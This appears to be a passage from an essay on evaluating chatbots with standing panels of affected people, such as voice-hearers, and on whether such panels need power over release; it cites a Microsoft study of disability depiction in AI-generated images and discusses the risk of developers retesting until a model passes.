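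### A standing panel and its power over release

A standing panel can judge the new policy's own replies, whereas stored rankings cover only old replies that the new policy may never produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that a high reward-model score is not enough and that developers must also evaluate the final system with held-out human judgements. If 15 voice-hearers each compared 20 pairs of answers from the old and new policies, the new one would have to win about 60% of the comparisons before the developer could be confident that the group preferred it. Keeping the same members makes successive versions easier to compare, but every result then depends on the tastes of the same 15 people.

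The closest documented case of a developer doing something similar is from Microsoft, though it concerns images. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports that two disability experts reviewed images generated from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability. They found especially high defect rates in images of people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. Microsoft's researchers then spent three months working with three organisations representing these groups. The organisations defined what a good depiction would be, and each agreed to curate 400 images.

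The experts' review changed which groups the researchers worked with, and the organisations' work provided a standard for later tests. Thieme and colleagues did not change the image model, leaving that to future work. The review also relied on expertise in disability rather than lived experience of it. No developer appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which an affected group's separate judgements of a chatbot's answers stopped or altered a release.

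This supports the objection that an evaluator without power over release changes nothing. A company could learn that its chatbot fails voice-hearers, release it anyway and mention the panel in its publicity. Adding the group's rankings to the crowd data at least changes the model a little.

However, the change can be too small to matter, as when 300 pooled comparisons moved a probability by 0.0015, and nobody outside the company can see it. Clinics, regulators and voice-hearers can act on a published test result. But this works only if the panel may publish its findings, and a company that fears bad results has little reason to allow that. The objection is therefore right about private, advisory panels. For a panel to have real influence, the developer would have to announce in advance the minimum score, who may override it and whether they must explain why.

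The announcement should also limit retesting. Under the release rule described earlier, a reward model whose true accuracy is exactly 60% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can recruit a new panel after each failure, up to five panels in total, the chance that the model passes at least once rises to 23%.
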